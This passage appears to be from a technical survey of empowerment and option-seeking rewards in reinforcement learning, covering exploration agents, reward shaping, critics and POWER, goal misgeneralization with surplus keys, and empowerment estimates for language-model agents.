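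*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) describes an agent trained on a long list of explicit goals in the same game, many of them particular inventory counts. After a billion steps, the agent collected nine pieces of wood in 98 per cent of attempts, made a wooden pickaxe in nearly all of them and made a stone pickaxe in 91 per cent. It almost never made an iron pickaxe or an iron sword. An agent can therefore learn to gather materials and make tools without any measure of options, if someone tells it which inventories to aim for. SEE does not need the list of goals, but its designers still chose inventories as the goals.

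The house has a similar alternative explanation. Placing a table uses up wood and placing a plant uses up a sapling, so the classifier can use the inventory to recognise a skill that places them. The agent could end up surrounded by tables and plants even if they gave no protection. Comparing how often agents place objects with and without enemies nearby could separate the two explanations.

### An agent that seeks unpredictable futures

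The earlier result of about 5.5 achievements comes from Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*. Two of its authors, Catherine Ji and Benjamin Eysenbach, also worked on SEE. (The first author is Faisal Mohamed, not the Shakir Mohamed who developed VIM.)

Their method, C-TeC, trains a contrastive classifier to judge which later states go with a given state and action, and rewards the agent when the match is poor. If the classifier were perfect, the average reward would be

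$$\mathbb{E}[r(s,a)]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s_+\mid s,a)\,\|\,p(s_+)\big)$$

where $p(s_+\mid s,a)$ is the distribution of later states after this action and $p(s_+)$ is the distribution of later states over all the agent's recent experience. The reward is highest, at 0, when the action leaves the future as open as the agent's whole experience.

Suppose an agent in the three-branch world has visited all seven rooms equally often, only rooms count as later states, and the agent picks doors at random. Going to Hub then earns $-\log_2(7/4)$, or −0.81 bits, going to Fork earns −1.81 and going to Passage earns −2.81. The reward ranks the branches by their number of doors, as an option count does, but it does not depend on whether the agent controls which door opens. Unlike a visit-count bonus, it is higher for familiar places. If the agent goes to Hub every time, Hub's rooms make up more and more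 of its experience and the reward for going there rises towards 0.

In practice the classifier makes mistakes, which add a reward for situations it has not yet learned to predict. In a test, random static on a screen did not distract the agent, because noise that changes independently at every step does not help the classifier match states.

Mohamed and colleagues tested C-TeC on a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated humanoid, each in a maze, and on a robot arm that has to move a cube between bins. C-TeC covered more positions than two agents that seek prediction error, one that spreads its visits across states, and one that acts at random. The humanoid learned to get out of its U-shaped maze by jumping over the wall, which the agents trained with the other rewards never did. Compared with ETD, a recent method that rewards distance in time from states already visited, C-TeC did better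 with the humanoid, worse with the arm, about equally well with the four-legged robot, and much better in Crafter.

In Craftax-Classic, SEE unlocked more achievements than the two prediction-error agents and E3B, a method related to visit counts. Those agents, which were rewarded for exploring, also collected things and unlocked achievements, even though their rewards don't measure control. The gap of about two achievements is weak evidence that empowerment is the better reward, because the agents used different learning algorithms, SEE used more simulator steps, and SEE's classifier concentrated on the part of the game that most achievements change.

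### Several agents at once

Other agents can limit what an agent is able to do. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* extends the linear channel with noise to this case by treating everyone else's actions as additional noise. In one dimension, an agent's empowerment is

$$\tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{\text{effect of its own actions}}{\text{sensor noise}+\text{effect of others' actions}}\right)$$

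with all effects measured as variances. If an agent's own effect is 15 and the sensor noise is 1, it has 2 bits. If another agent adds noise of 4, it has only 1 bit. In the full calculation, each agent in turn works out the best way to spread its effort given what the others are doing, until none can gain by changing. The agents do not learn. They recompute their empowerment from the equations of motion at every step and act to increase it.

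In one experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums, each of which controlled its own hinge. Each pendulum's reward counted only its own angle as an outcome. When one was much stronger, it swung upright and stayed there, holding the weaker one back through the tendon. When they were similarly strong, both could get upright, though each then usually had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum did. When both were too weak, neither got up. The reward had no term for the other pendulum, so the stronger pendulum's dominance was a side effect of keeping its own options open.

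One pendulum then maximised the other's empowerment instead of its own. The helped pendulum reached the upright position with much less strength than it had needed before, and it needed even less when the helper was stronger.

The other experiment used a simulated flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. Without empowerment, the flock soon moved in a single direction, and each agent had less and less influence over its own heading. When every agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock divided into two streams moving in opposite directions, and the agents kept more of that influence. In a version with 100 agents, 99 maximised the empowerment of one leader. Those 99 aligned with each other, and the leader moved against them.

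Each agent counted only its own heading, and the results depend on that choice. In an earlier study, agents that tried to keep many different views of their surroundings reachable formed a flock that moved together.

### Which predicted behaviours have appeared

| Behaviour | Where it appeared | What counted as an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Avoiding lava in the block world, with no deaths in about 50 trials | The agent's position |
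| | Dodging and killing enemies in the survival game, in selected episodes | The inventory |
| Gathering resources | Fetching earth to cross lava | The agent's position |
| | Collecting wood, stone and saplings in the survival game | The inventory |
| Making and using tools | Crafting tables, swords and pickaxes in the survival game | The inventory, which includes swords and pickaxes |
| Changing the environment | Staircases, tunnels and dams in the block world | The agent's position |
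| | Houses of plants and tables in the survival game, in selected episodes | The inventory |
| Restricting or helping another agent | Linked pendulums | One pendulum's angle |

The evidence for instrumental behaviour is strongest for survival, since neither measure included health. In the block world, the agent only compared the scores of the next states, so its survival also cannot come from adding up positive rewards over a longer life.

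The clearest example of resource gathering also comes from the block world, where a block of earth had value only for the places it let the agent reach. In the survival game, materials are part of what the agent is rewarded for controlling, so gathering them is partly built into the reward.

The evidence for tools is even weaker. Agents made swords and pickaxes only in an environment where having them counted directly as an outcome. A stricter test would run SEE in the same game but count only the agent's position as an outcome. A pickaxe would then be worth making only if it let the agent through rock it could not otherwise pass.

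## Adding an option reward to a task reward

The agents in the last section learned or acted without a task. Most designers do have a task, and the simplest way to use an option measure alongside it is to add the measure to the task reward with a weight $\beta$:

$$r'(s)=r(s)+\beta\,\mathfrak E(s)$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the more task reward the agent will give up for a bit of empowerment.

### Paying for the same options twice

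A state's optimal value already includes the value of its options for the task. Suppose one of Hub's rooms gives a reward of 1 per step and the other three give nothing. At $\gamma=0.9$, Hub's optimal value is 9, although Hub itself gives no reward, because the agent can reach the good room. A bonus for Hub's empowerment rewards access to that room a second time, and also rewards access to three rooms that are useless in this task.

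Adding an option reward can stop the agent from doing the task at all. If the agent may wait at Hub, its one-step empowerment there is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, while a room has 0 bits. The agent receives $2.32\beta$ for each step it waits and 1 for each step it spends in the good room. It enters the room at once if $\beta$ is below about 0.43 and waits forever if $\beta$ is above that. This threshold doesn't depend on the discount factor, since both rewards continue forever.

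The threshold is proportional to the reward of the best room, so a weight that is safe for one task may be unsafe for another. If the four rewards are uniform draws between 0 and 1, an agent at Hub with $\beta=0.2$ never enters a room in about 5 per cent of tasks. With $\beta=0.3$ this rises to about 24 per cent. The threshold is much lower in tasks that reward the agent only once, on reaching a goal. If the good room gives a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing afterwards, the threshold is $(1-\gamma)/2.32$, which is 0.043 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.0043 at $\gamma=0.99$.

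The bonus also distorts which branch the agent chooses. In the task from the background section, the best room gives 0.9 per step and is behind Fork. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.37, the agent ignores that room and goes to wait at Hub.

One defence of such a bonus is that the task reward may be incomplete. If the agent will later get other tasks, its current task value leaves out what Hub's options are worth for those tasks, and a bonus can stand in for the missing value. Krakovna's and Turner's penalties for closing off options have this purpose. The designer then has to decide how much task reward a bit is worth, which again depends on which later tasks are likely.

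The other defence is that the agent doesn't yet know how to do the task. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) divide the value of an agent's situation into the value of opportunity, which is what its physical state is worth given only its initial beliefs, and the value of information, which is what its experience adds to that. For example, searching an empty part of a maze has value because it narrows the remaining search. They point out that common learning algorithms don't account for the value of information, and they interpret many intrinsic rewards, including empowerment, as attempts to make up for this. Such a bonus is no longer useful once the agent has learned the task.

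### An early attempt to merge the two

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, put both rewards into a single equation for the optimal value:

$$V^*(s)=\max_{\pi,q}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\alpha R(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\beta\log\frac{q(a\mid s',s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}+\gamma V^*(s')\right]\right]$$

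Here $q$ is a decoder that infers the action from the states before and after it. With $\beta=0$ the equation is the ordinary one for optimal value, and with $\alpha=0$ the agent accumulates one-step empowerment. Leibfried and colleagues proved that the equation has a unique solution. Their method finds it by running a version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm inside each value update.

The agent receives the extra term only if it varies its actions, whereas it would receive a plain bonus just for being at Hub. In the example with one good room, let $\alpha=\beta=1$ and measure information in nats. A plain bonus of $\ln 5$, or 1.61 per step, would keep the agent at Hub forever. Under the merged equation, the agent waits with a probability of about 39 per cent at each step and otherwise almost always enters the good room. Further training does not eliminate the waiting, because the weight is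 permanent.

In simulated robot tasks, the merged method learned faster at first than several standard algorithms, for example with a four-legged robot. A variant that added a separately learned empowerment signal to soft actor-critic, a strong algorithm of the time, helped at first with a hopping robot and a humanoid. Neither method was consistently better than soft actor-critic alone. Leibfried and colleagues suggested that the task reward may conflict with empowerment when it favors states with little empowerment. They left changing the weights during training to future work.

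### Letting the bonus fade

Empowerment doesn't fall as the agent revisits a state, so the designer has to reduce its weight, for example by setting the bonus at Hub to $2.32/\sqrt N$ on the $N$th step the agent spends there. The bonus drops below 1 on the sixth step, and the agent then enters the good room. Until then the agent treats options as an end in themselves, since it gives up task reward to keep them, but afterward they matter only for what they contribute to the task.

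Lidayan and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for bonuses that reward increases in a running total, such as the number of different states visited during training. If the total never falls and has an upper limit, the policy that maximises the combined reward eventually comes arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task. This is because the total must at some point stop rising noticeably, after which the bonus is close to zero.

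In one test, an agent chose among 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. When the agent got a bonus for the number of different levers it had tried so far, it tried more of them and still settled on the right one. When the bonus was for variety in its last ten pulls, the agent kept switching between the right lever and the others. A permanent empowerment bonus has the same defect as the variety bonus, because the agent can keep earning it indefinitely.

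The bonus continues to affect the critic for a while after it is switched off. Suppose an agent with $\beta=1$ has waited at Hub until its critic's estimate for Hub is 23.2, and the designer then sets $\beta$ to 0. At $\gamma=0.9$ and a learning rate of 0.1, each further wait lowers the estimate by 1 per cent. Even if the critic already correctly values being in the good room at 10, the agent waits another 84 steps before it enters. A fading bonus is therefore only a learning aid if training continues long enough after the bonus has gone.

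### Seeking options before the task begins

The designer can also use the two rewards one after the other. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) computes the empowerment of every state, trains an agent on that reward alone, and then starts the policy on a task in the same world. In the paper's gridworld, 32-step empowerment gives the agent little to learn because it is nearly the same in every state, as long-horizon empowerment would be in the ten-by-ten maze.

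Pretraining on the option reward avoids double counting because the agent never receives both rewards at once. If the agent then learns from the task reward, the pretrained policy is just a starting point. If it gets no further training, it keeps seeking options and waits at Hub whatever the rooms contain. Even with further training, an agent that has learned never to leave Hub won't find the reward that would change its behaviour unless it still takes some random actions.

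### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding rewards that guide an agent towards a goal. It can go badly wrong. An agent learning to ride a bicycle, which received extra reward for getting closer to its goal, learned to ride in circles and collect that reward again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced problems of this type to the form of the added reward and proposed a form that avoids them. The designer chooses any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and pays the agent for discounted changes in it:

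$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over an endless future, these payments cancel in pairs. The agent receives $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ on the first step and loses the same amount on the second, and so on, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0)$$

The total depends only on where the agent starts, so it cannot change which policy is best.

The table applies this to Hub, with $\Phi=\beta\mathfrak E$, $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. All figures are discounted totals.

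| Plan at Hub | Task reward | Plain bonus | Task plus bonus | Shaping reward | Task plus shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the good room at once | 9.0 | 2.3 | 11.3 | −2.3 | 6.7 |
| Wait ten steps, then enter | 3.1 | 15.9 | 19.1 | −2.3 | 0.8 |
| Wait forever | 0 | 23.2 | 23.2 | −2.3 | −2.3 |

Waiting forever is best with the plain bonus, but with shaping every plan loses the same 2.3, so entering at once stays best. It would still be best with a weight of 1,000. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any other added reward may lead to a worse policy, unless one assumes more about the environment.

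An option measure used as a potential is therefore a learning aid at any weight. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for standard algorithms that store a value for every state and action, shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the initial values and giving no shaping reward. The potential acts as a first guess at how good each state is, which the algorithm then corrects with experience.

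The guess may be bad. Using empowerment as the potential gives every room an initial value of 0, including the room with the reward. Entering any room gives the agent an immediate shaping reward of −2.32, while waiting once gives −0.23, so early in training the agent may avoid the doors. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of shaping depends on the initial values and the task's rewards, and that adding a suitable constant to the potential can increase that benefit.

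Lidayan and colleagues found a similar difficulty in Mountain Car, a test in which a car must first climb the opposite slope to gather enough speed to reach a flag. When they rewarded the agent for its distance from the bottom of the valley, it learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it ends the episode and so the bonus. Using the distance as a potential removed this incentive but did not speed up learning, possibly because the agent lost reward each time the car rolled back. The best version used the greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed over time, which doesn't fall when the car rolls back. With this version, the agent reached the flag sooner.

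The guarantee can also fail when episodes end. After $N$ steps, the discounted added rewards sum to $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$, so the agent gains by ending in a state with a high potential. If an episode at Hub lasts ten steps, entering the good room earns 5.86, while waiting until the end gives a final potential term of $0.81\beta$. The agent therefore waits once $\beta$ exceeds about 7.2, again valuing options for their own sake. Setting the potential to 0 at the end of the episode removes the problem.

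Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, extend the idea to bonuses that do not have this form. As *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains, their method in effect lets the agent collect its bonuses and then subtracts them all on the last step. In two small gridworld tests, the method kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training. Lidayan and colleagues object that information keeps its value after an episode ends. This objection is weaker for empowerment, because Hub's doors are of no use to an agent whose episode is over.

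### Estimating empowerment from recorded data

In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) add empowerment to a task reward in much larger worlds. They estimate empowerment from recordings of another agent's behaviour, without running any skills in the environment. Each recorded step contains only a state, the action taken and the next state, with no reward or skill label.

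This works because effective empowerment depends on the skills only through their occupancy measures, and an occupancy measure obeys a recursion much like the one for a critic:

$$d^z(s_+\mid s,a)=\gamma\sum_{x}P(x\mid s,a)\,d^z(s_+\mid x)+\begin{cases}1-\gamma&\text{if }s_+=s\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is the skill, $s_+$ a future state and $x$ the state that follows the action. Suppose the recordings come from an agent that opened Hub's doors at random. The agent never ran a skill that always opens the second door, but the recordings show where that door leads, and the recursion computes the skill's occupancy from those transitions.

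The algorithm repeats the following steps with 50 skills.

1. Train networks to predict each skill's occupancy by temporal-difference learning on the recorded moves. The networks represent states as vectors, and each skill's future is a normal distribution around a point, which makes it easy to sample.
2. Change the skills so that their predicted futures become easier to tell apart. A penalty keeps their actions close to the recorded ones.

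After training, the estimate for a state is the mutual information between the skill and the predicted future. Like Ji and colleagues, Garg and colleagues add noise so that trivial differences don't count, but they add it to the actions instead of the states.

Nobody can calculate the exact empowerment in these environments, so Garg and colleagues judged the results by eye. In a maze, the estimates were highest at the two corridor junctions. In an arena with a ball, they peaked next to the ball. They fell sharply at the entrances of teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, as they should when the next state is random. None of four older estimators adapted to recorded data gave a comparable map, though one captured the coarse trends.

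The penalty in the second step limits what the estimate can detect. When Garg and colleagues made the penalty ten times larger on one soccer dataset, in which the robot near the ball mostly dribbled, the estimate dropped exactly where the ball was, because the skills copied the dribbling and no longer differed from one another. The estimate is therefore closer to the control an agent could exert while staying near the recorded behaviour than to potential empowerment in the full sense.

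### What the bonus added

Garg and colleagues avoid a plain empowerment reward because it would discourage the agent from leaving states with high empowerment. They train a network to predict, for each action, the highest empowerment anywhere on the trajectory that contains it, including states before the action. The agent then chooses actions with a high sum of the task critic's value and $\beta$ times this prediction.

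Once an agent has reached Hub, waiting and opening any door all have the same bonus of 2.32, because the trajectory has already passed through Hub. The trap at Hub therefore disappears at any weight. The agent can still choose wrongly at Start, because a route through Hub has a bonus of 2.32 and one through Fork has a bonus of 2, the empowerment of Start itself. In the background section's task, a weight above about 7.5 would send the agent to Hub and away from the better room. Garg and colleagues reduce the weight to zero over the first half of training, leaving only the task reward in the second half, and found that this worked better than a constant weight.

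They tested it on four tasks from OGBench, a collection of simulated environments with recorded data. A four-legged robot had to cross a maze or push a ball to a goal, a point had to cross a maze with teleporters, and a robot arm had to move a cube. The agent received a task reward only when it reached the goal. Half of each training batch came from the recordings used to train the estimator.

| Task | Datasets where the bonus improved on the base agent | Datasets where it made little difference |
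|---|---|---|
| Moving a cube | Play, noisy | None |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | Navigate, stitch | Explore (near-random behaviour) |
| Maze with teleporters | Stitch | Navigate |
| Pushing a ball | None | Navigate, stitch |

Garg and colleagues found that adding empowerment to a novelty bonus worked better than the novelty bonus alone in the cube task and both mazes. They do not claim that empowerment on its own beats novelty. Their novelty bonus was random network distillation, which rewards states whose features a trained network cannot yet predict. Adding empowerment also sped up SUPE, a method that learns skills from recordings and explores with them, in the cube task and with the four-legged robot.

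The failure with the ball is surprising, because the empowerment map there was highest near the ball. The robot started about three units behind the ball and had to reach it before pushing it, which seems ideal for the bonus. Perhaps the recordings had already taught the agent to approach the ball, and its difficulty was in aiming.

The gains also depend on tuning. For each task and dataset, Garg and colleagues tried weights of 3, 10 and 30 and reported the best, averaged over five seeds. The base agent had no weight to tune, so the comparison with it favours the option reward. The novelty bonus was also tuned over three weights. With the cube, a weight of 10 worked best and a weight of 3 helped only slightly. In the maze, all three weights helped.

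## Whether critics trained only on task reward learn these quantities

In all the methods so far, a designer chose an option measure and built it into the reward. A critic trained only on task reward might come to approximate such a measure anyway, because value functions record how well an agent can achieve different goals. Turner and colleagues cite several earlier papers for this claim about value functions.

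The question covers three separate claims:

- The critic's output tracks an option measure. For example, its estimate is higher for Hub than for Passage because Hub has more doors.
- The network's internal features encode an option measure, whether or not the output depends on it. A chess network trained only on wins and losses might have a feature that follows mobility or material, for instance. Researchers look for such features with linear probes, which are simple models that predict a quantity from a network's activations.
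- The policy seeks options where the task gives it no reason to. An example is an agent that goes to Hub when its task rewards it just as well elsewhere.

Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for the others, since an actor and its critic can learn different things.

### Four ways to train the same critic

The three-branch world is small enough to calculate what a fully trained critic would estimate, so the figures here come from that calculation rather than an experiment. At $\gamma=0.9$, dividing the estimates for Hub, Fork and Passage by 9 gives average rewards per step, which are comparable with POWER.

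Suppose the agent always has the task from the background section. The correct estimates are 0.6 for Hub, 0.9 for Fork and 0.7 for Passage. The critic needs only one number per state, and the number of doors doesn't matter. If someone bricked up the three doors at Hub that the agent never uses, the correct estimate for Hub would still be 0.6.

A single-task critic can still resemble an option measure by chance. If the room rewards are random, the correct estimates rank Hub first, Fork second and Passage last in 8 out of 21 tasks (38 per cent), while a random ordering would do so 17 per cent of the time. If one critic ranks the branches by number of doors, that is therefore weak evidence that it measures options.

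Now suppose the room rewards change in every episode, and neither the actor nor the critic receives them as input. The actor can't tell which door is best, so it earns 1/2 on average whatever it does, and the critic's estimate is 1/2 for all three branches. Training on more tasks doesn't change this. Having more options helps only if the agent can find out its task before it has to choose.

Suppose the actor receives the room rewards but the critic does not, and episodes begin equally often at Hub, Fork and Passage whatever the task. A well-trained actor always enters the best room available. The critic has to average over tasks, so it learns values of 4/5 for Hub, 2/3 for Fork and 1/2 for Passage, which equal the states' POWER.

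Critics rarely have less information than their actors, but the same numbers appear in ordinary training if the agent learns its task late. Suppose the agent can read its task only after it has left Start, so that keeping options open is part of doing the task well. A critic that scores actions must then score the move to Hub before the task is known, and the correct score, rescaled in the same way, is again 4/5.

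In the final case, the actor is still informed and the critic uninformed, but every episode begins at Start. An optimal actor goes to Passage only when Passage's room is the best of the seven. The best of seven uniform draws averages 7/8 wherever it is, so the critic learns 7/8 for Hub, Fork and Passage alike. Its estimates therefore don't reflect how many options each state offers, even though the actor uses those options optimally.

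| Training arrangement | Episodes begin at | Hub | Fork | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed task | Any state | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Changing tasks, known to neither network | Any state | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Changing tasks, known only to the actor | Hub, Fork and Passage equally often | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Changing tasks, known only to the actor | Start | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

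Exploration brings back some of the differences. If the actor picks a random branch at Start 10 per cent of the time, the estimates in the last row become 0.87, 0.85 and 0.80. Their order matches POWER's, but the gap between Hub and Passage is 0.07 instead of 0.30. The estimates are 1/2 everywhere for an untrained actor that opens doors at random and 7/8 everywhere for a perfect one, so this critic could resemble POWER only while the actor is partly trained.

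The learning rule also matters, because temporal-difference learning calculates the estimate for Hub from the estimates for its rooms. Suppose long episodes begin equally often in Hub, Fork, Passage and each of the seven rooms. An agent that starts in a room earns 1/2 on average, while one that chose the room from Hub earns 4/5. The uninformed critic has only one estimate for each room. Four fifths of the episodes spent in one of Hub's rooms began in that room, so its estimate settles at 0.56, and temporal-difference learning gives Hub the same value. The same calculation gives 0.556 for Fork, so the difference between Hub and Fork nearly disappears. A critic that averaged complete returns from Hub would still estimate 0.8.

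### POWER for agents that make mistakes

The critic learns the value of what its actor does, so the natural comparison is with the version of POWER that Turner and colleagues define for imperfect agents. Let $\text{pol}$ be a function that takes a reward function and a discount factor and returns a policy, informally the best one the agent knows. For $\gamma$ below 1,

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\Big[(1-\gamma)\,V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s')\Big]$$

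where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ under that policy. If $\text{pol}$ always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the world of astronomically many buttons. They start one step earlier, where half of the buttons lead to each of the two states compared before. There are five final rooms, two of which are almost impossible to find by trial and error. With uniform rewards and a very long horizon, an agent that presses buttons at random has a POWER of 1/2 at the beginning. An agent that has learned everything except the two special buttons can choose the best of three rooms, which gives it a POWER of 3/4. An agent with full knowledge can choose the best of five, which gives it 5/6.

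Two of the training arrangements match this definition directly. When neither network is given the task, $\text{pol}$ returns the same policy for every reward function, and every branch scores 1/2. When the actor is given the task and episodes start equally often in each branch, $\text{pol}$ returns an optimal policy for each reward function, and the critic learns ordinary POWER.

The critic whose episodes all begin at Start matches no version of POWER. Passage leads to one room, so it scores 1/2 under every $\text{pol}$, but this critic gives it 7/8. The difference is in the tasks that enter the average. An uninformed critic that averages complete returns learns

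$$\hat V(s)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim P(R\,\mid\, \text{agent visits } s)}\Big[V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s)\Big]$$

POWER averages over the same reward distribution at every state, while a critic that isn't given the task averages over the tasks of the agents that visited each state. The two averages agree if the states an agent visits don't depend on its task. The better an agent pursues its task, the more its location depends on that task, so such a critic can't learn POWER from skilled agents' data.

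### Critics that receive a goal

When one agent learns many tasks, its critic usually receives the task as an input. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (*Universal Value Function Approximators*, 2015) trained a single network $V(s,g)$ to estimate the value of state $s$ when the goal is $g$, and found that it could generalise to goals not seen in training.

Suppose a critic of this kind is trained on a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 before that. The optimal value $V^*(s,g)$ it learns to estimate is then Krakovna and colleagues' reachability of $g$ from $s$, with the task's discount factor. At $\gamma=0.9$, an accurate critic gives Hub a value of 0.9 when the goal is one of its four rooms and 0 when it is one of the other three. Summing these values over all goals gives 3.6 for Hub, 1.8 for Fork and 0.9 for Passage, which are their graded option counts.

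For any one goal, however, the critic outputs only 0.9 or 0 at Hub, so someone has to run it once per goal and add up the results to get 3.6.

The internal features may already contain the sum. Schaul and colleagues factor the values into one vector for the state and one for the goal. If the critic multiplies these two vectors by a dot product, $V(s,g)=\phi(s)\cdot\psi(g)$, the sum over goals is

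$$\sum_g V(s,g)=\phi(s)\cdot\sum_g\psi(g)$$

The second factor is the same for every state, so a linear probe can read the graded option count from the state's vector. In a network with a separate linear output for each of many tasks, the average output is likewise a linear function of the last-layer features, so those features encode average optimal value over the training tasks. Success with such a probe would follow from the critic's accuracy, so it would not be further evidence about how the critic works. The sum also covers only the goals used in training. If most of those goals were in Passage's room and the designer weighted the sum accordingly, Passage could score highest.

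Empowerment is different, because it also depends on where the agent ends up when it misses its goal. Suppose two landings each have three doors, and each door leads to its own intended room 80 per cent of the time. On the first landing, misses are split equally between the other two rooms. On the second, a miss always leads to the next room in a fixed cycle. A goal-conditioned critic gives 0.72 for every room from either landing, but empowerment is 0.66 bits on the first and 0.86 bits on the second, where the room reached is a better guide to the door chosen.

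Garg and colleagues' occupancy predictions contain the missing information. They come from the same kind of temporal-difference learning as a goal-conditioned critic, but they cover every pair of a skill and a future state. The critic covers only the pairs in which the future state is the skill's own goal.

### Structure shared between value functions

An earlier paper, *Structure in the Space of Value Functions* (Foster and Dayan, 2002), examined links between the value functions of different tasks. It applied an unsupervised model to the optimal value functions of many tasks in one environment to divide that environment into fragments. The fragments matched the environment's visible structure and helped an actor-critic agent learn to reach multiple goals.

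Such fragments arise, for example, when a room has only one door. Every goal outside the room must be reached through that door, so the values inside the room fall with distance from the door in the same way for all these goals. Turner and colleagues interpret a similar regularity in the work of Schaul and colleagues as a sign that some states are powerful, meaning valuable for many reward functions.

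A narrower explanation fits both results. Every value function depends on the same walls and doors, so the functions share patterns that a learner can save effort by storing once. One could calculate an option count from these patterns, but the network may never do so. In Foster and Dayan's work, a separate model found the fragments in existing value functions, so their result doesn't show what a critic extracts on its own. Generalisation to new goals could have an even simpler explanation, since neighbouring goals have similar values.

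Useful features can also omit options. *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes learning features from which a linear model can approximate the value functions of all stationary policies in an environment. If the task's reward is fixed and Hub's four rooms all give the same reward, Hub has the same value under every policy, so features that fit all these value functions perfectly need not encode that it has four doors.

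### Agents that collected surplus keys

The best-known behavioural evidence comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. The agent added keys to its inventory by touching them and used up one key to open each chest. It was rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

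The agent usually collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detours to get them delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys shown in the inventory display at the top of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest the agent may have learned it because keys were more frequent than rewards and correlated with them in training.

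This looks like seeking options where the task gives no reason to, since a key is a standard example of something with instrumental value. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes measuring a key's worth by how much having it increases the agent's empowerment. If the agent has time to reach every chest, we can work out what this measure predicts for surplus keys by counting the different sets of chests the agent could have opened by the end.

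| Keys held | Possible sets with 3 chests | In bits | Possible sets with 10 chests | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 11 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 7 | 2.81 | 56 | 5.81 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 176 | 7.46 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 386 | 8.59 |

With ten chests, each of these keys adds options, but with three chests the fourth key adds none, so an agent that measured options over chests would stop at three keys. Counting the inventory as an outcome wouldn't give it a reason to collect more, because keys leave the inventory only when a chest opens, so picking up a surplus key gives up the option of leaving it. The agents kept collecting, as one would expect if they had learned to like keys, so their behaviour is better evidence against a general option measure than for one.

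*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) builds the narrower explanation into a reward function. In its version of the game, the true goal rewards only chests, and the proxy goal rewards keys as well. The two goals lead to similar behaviour in most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, but the proxy goal leads to long detours in most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests. The table suggests that training on the first kind of level can't separate a liking for keys from an option measure either, because each key in those levels adds options.

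The key-collecting agent's behavior also provides no direct evidence about its critic. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic only in another game, CoinRun, where the agent's goal is a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. They compared the critic's output on 950 images. The output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin there made no discernible difference.

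They then made the end wall permeable. The actor went through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimates were highest just before it. The critic had learned to value the wall, but the actor had learned to move right. The two networks shared most of their layers, so sharing features does not guarantee sharing an objective. The critic's estimates also peaked where episodes normally ended, as a prediction of reward should. One would not expect this from a measure of how much an agent can still do.

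### Empowerment of language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, asked whether agents that are better at tasks also have more control over their surroundings. Their agents are language models that browse websites or use software tools. They measure effective empowerment, defined as the mutual information between the agent's next action and a later state, averaged over the states the agent encounters. Their method, EELMA, trains a contrastive classifier on text records of the agents' actions and observations. It uses neither reward nor a critic.

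In text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the state-by-state empowerment estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with directly calculated values. Agents with more empowerment also tended to earn more reward. Removing the instruction to reason before acting lowered empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle, and performance also fell. On WebArena, a set of realistic browsing tasks, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94 in three of the four domains. The relationship was flat in the fourth, online shopping, perhaps because the difficulty was reasoning about prices.

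The correlation pooled over WebArena was only 0.39, though higher than for simpler measures of diversity such as the number of states visited (−0.04 to 0.16). The WebArena comparison also covered only four models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and a version of Qwen2.5.

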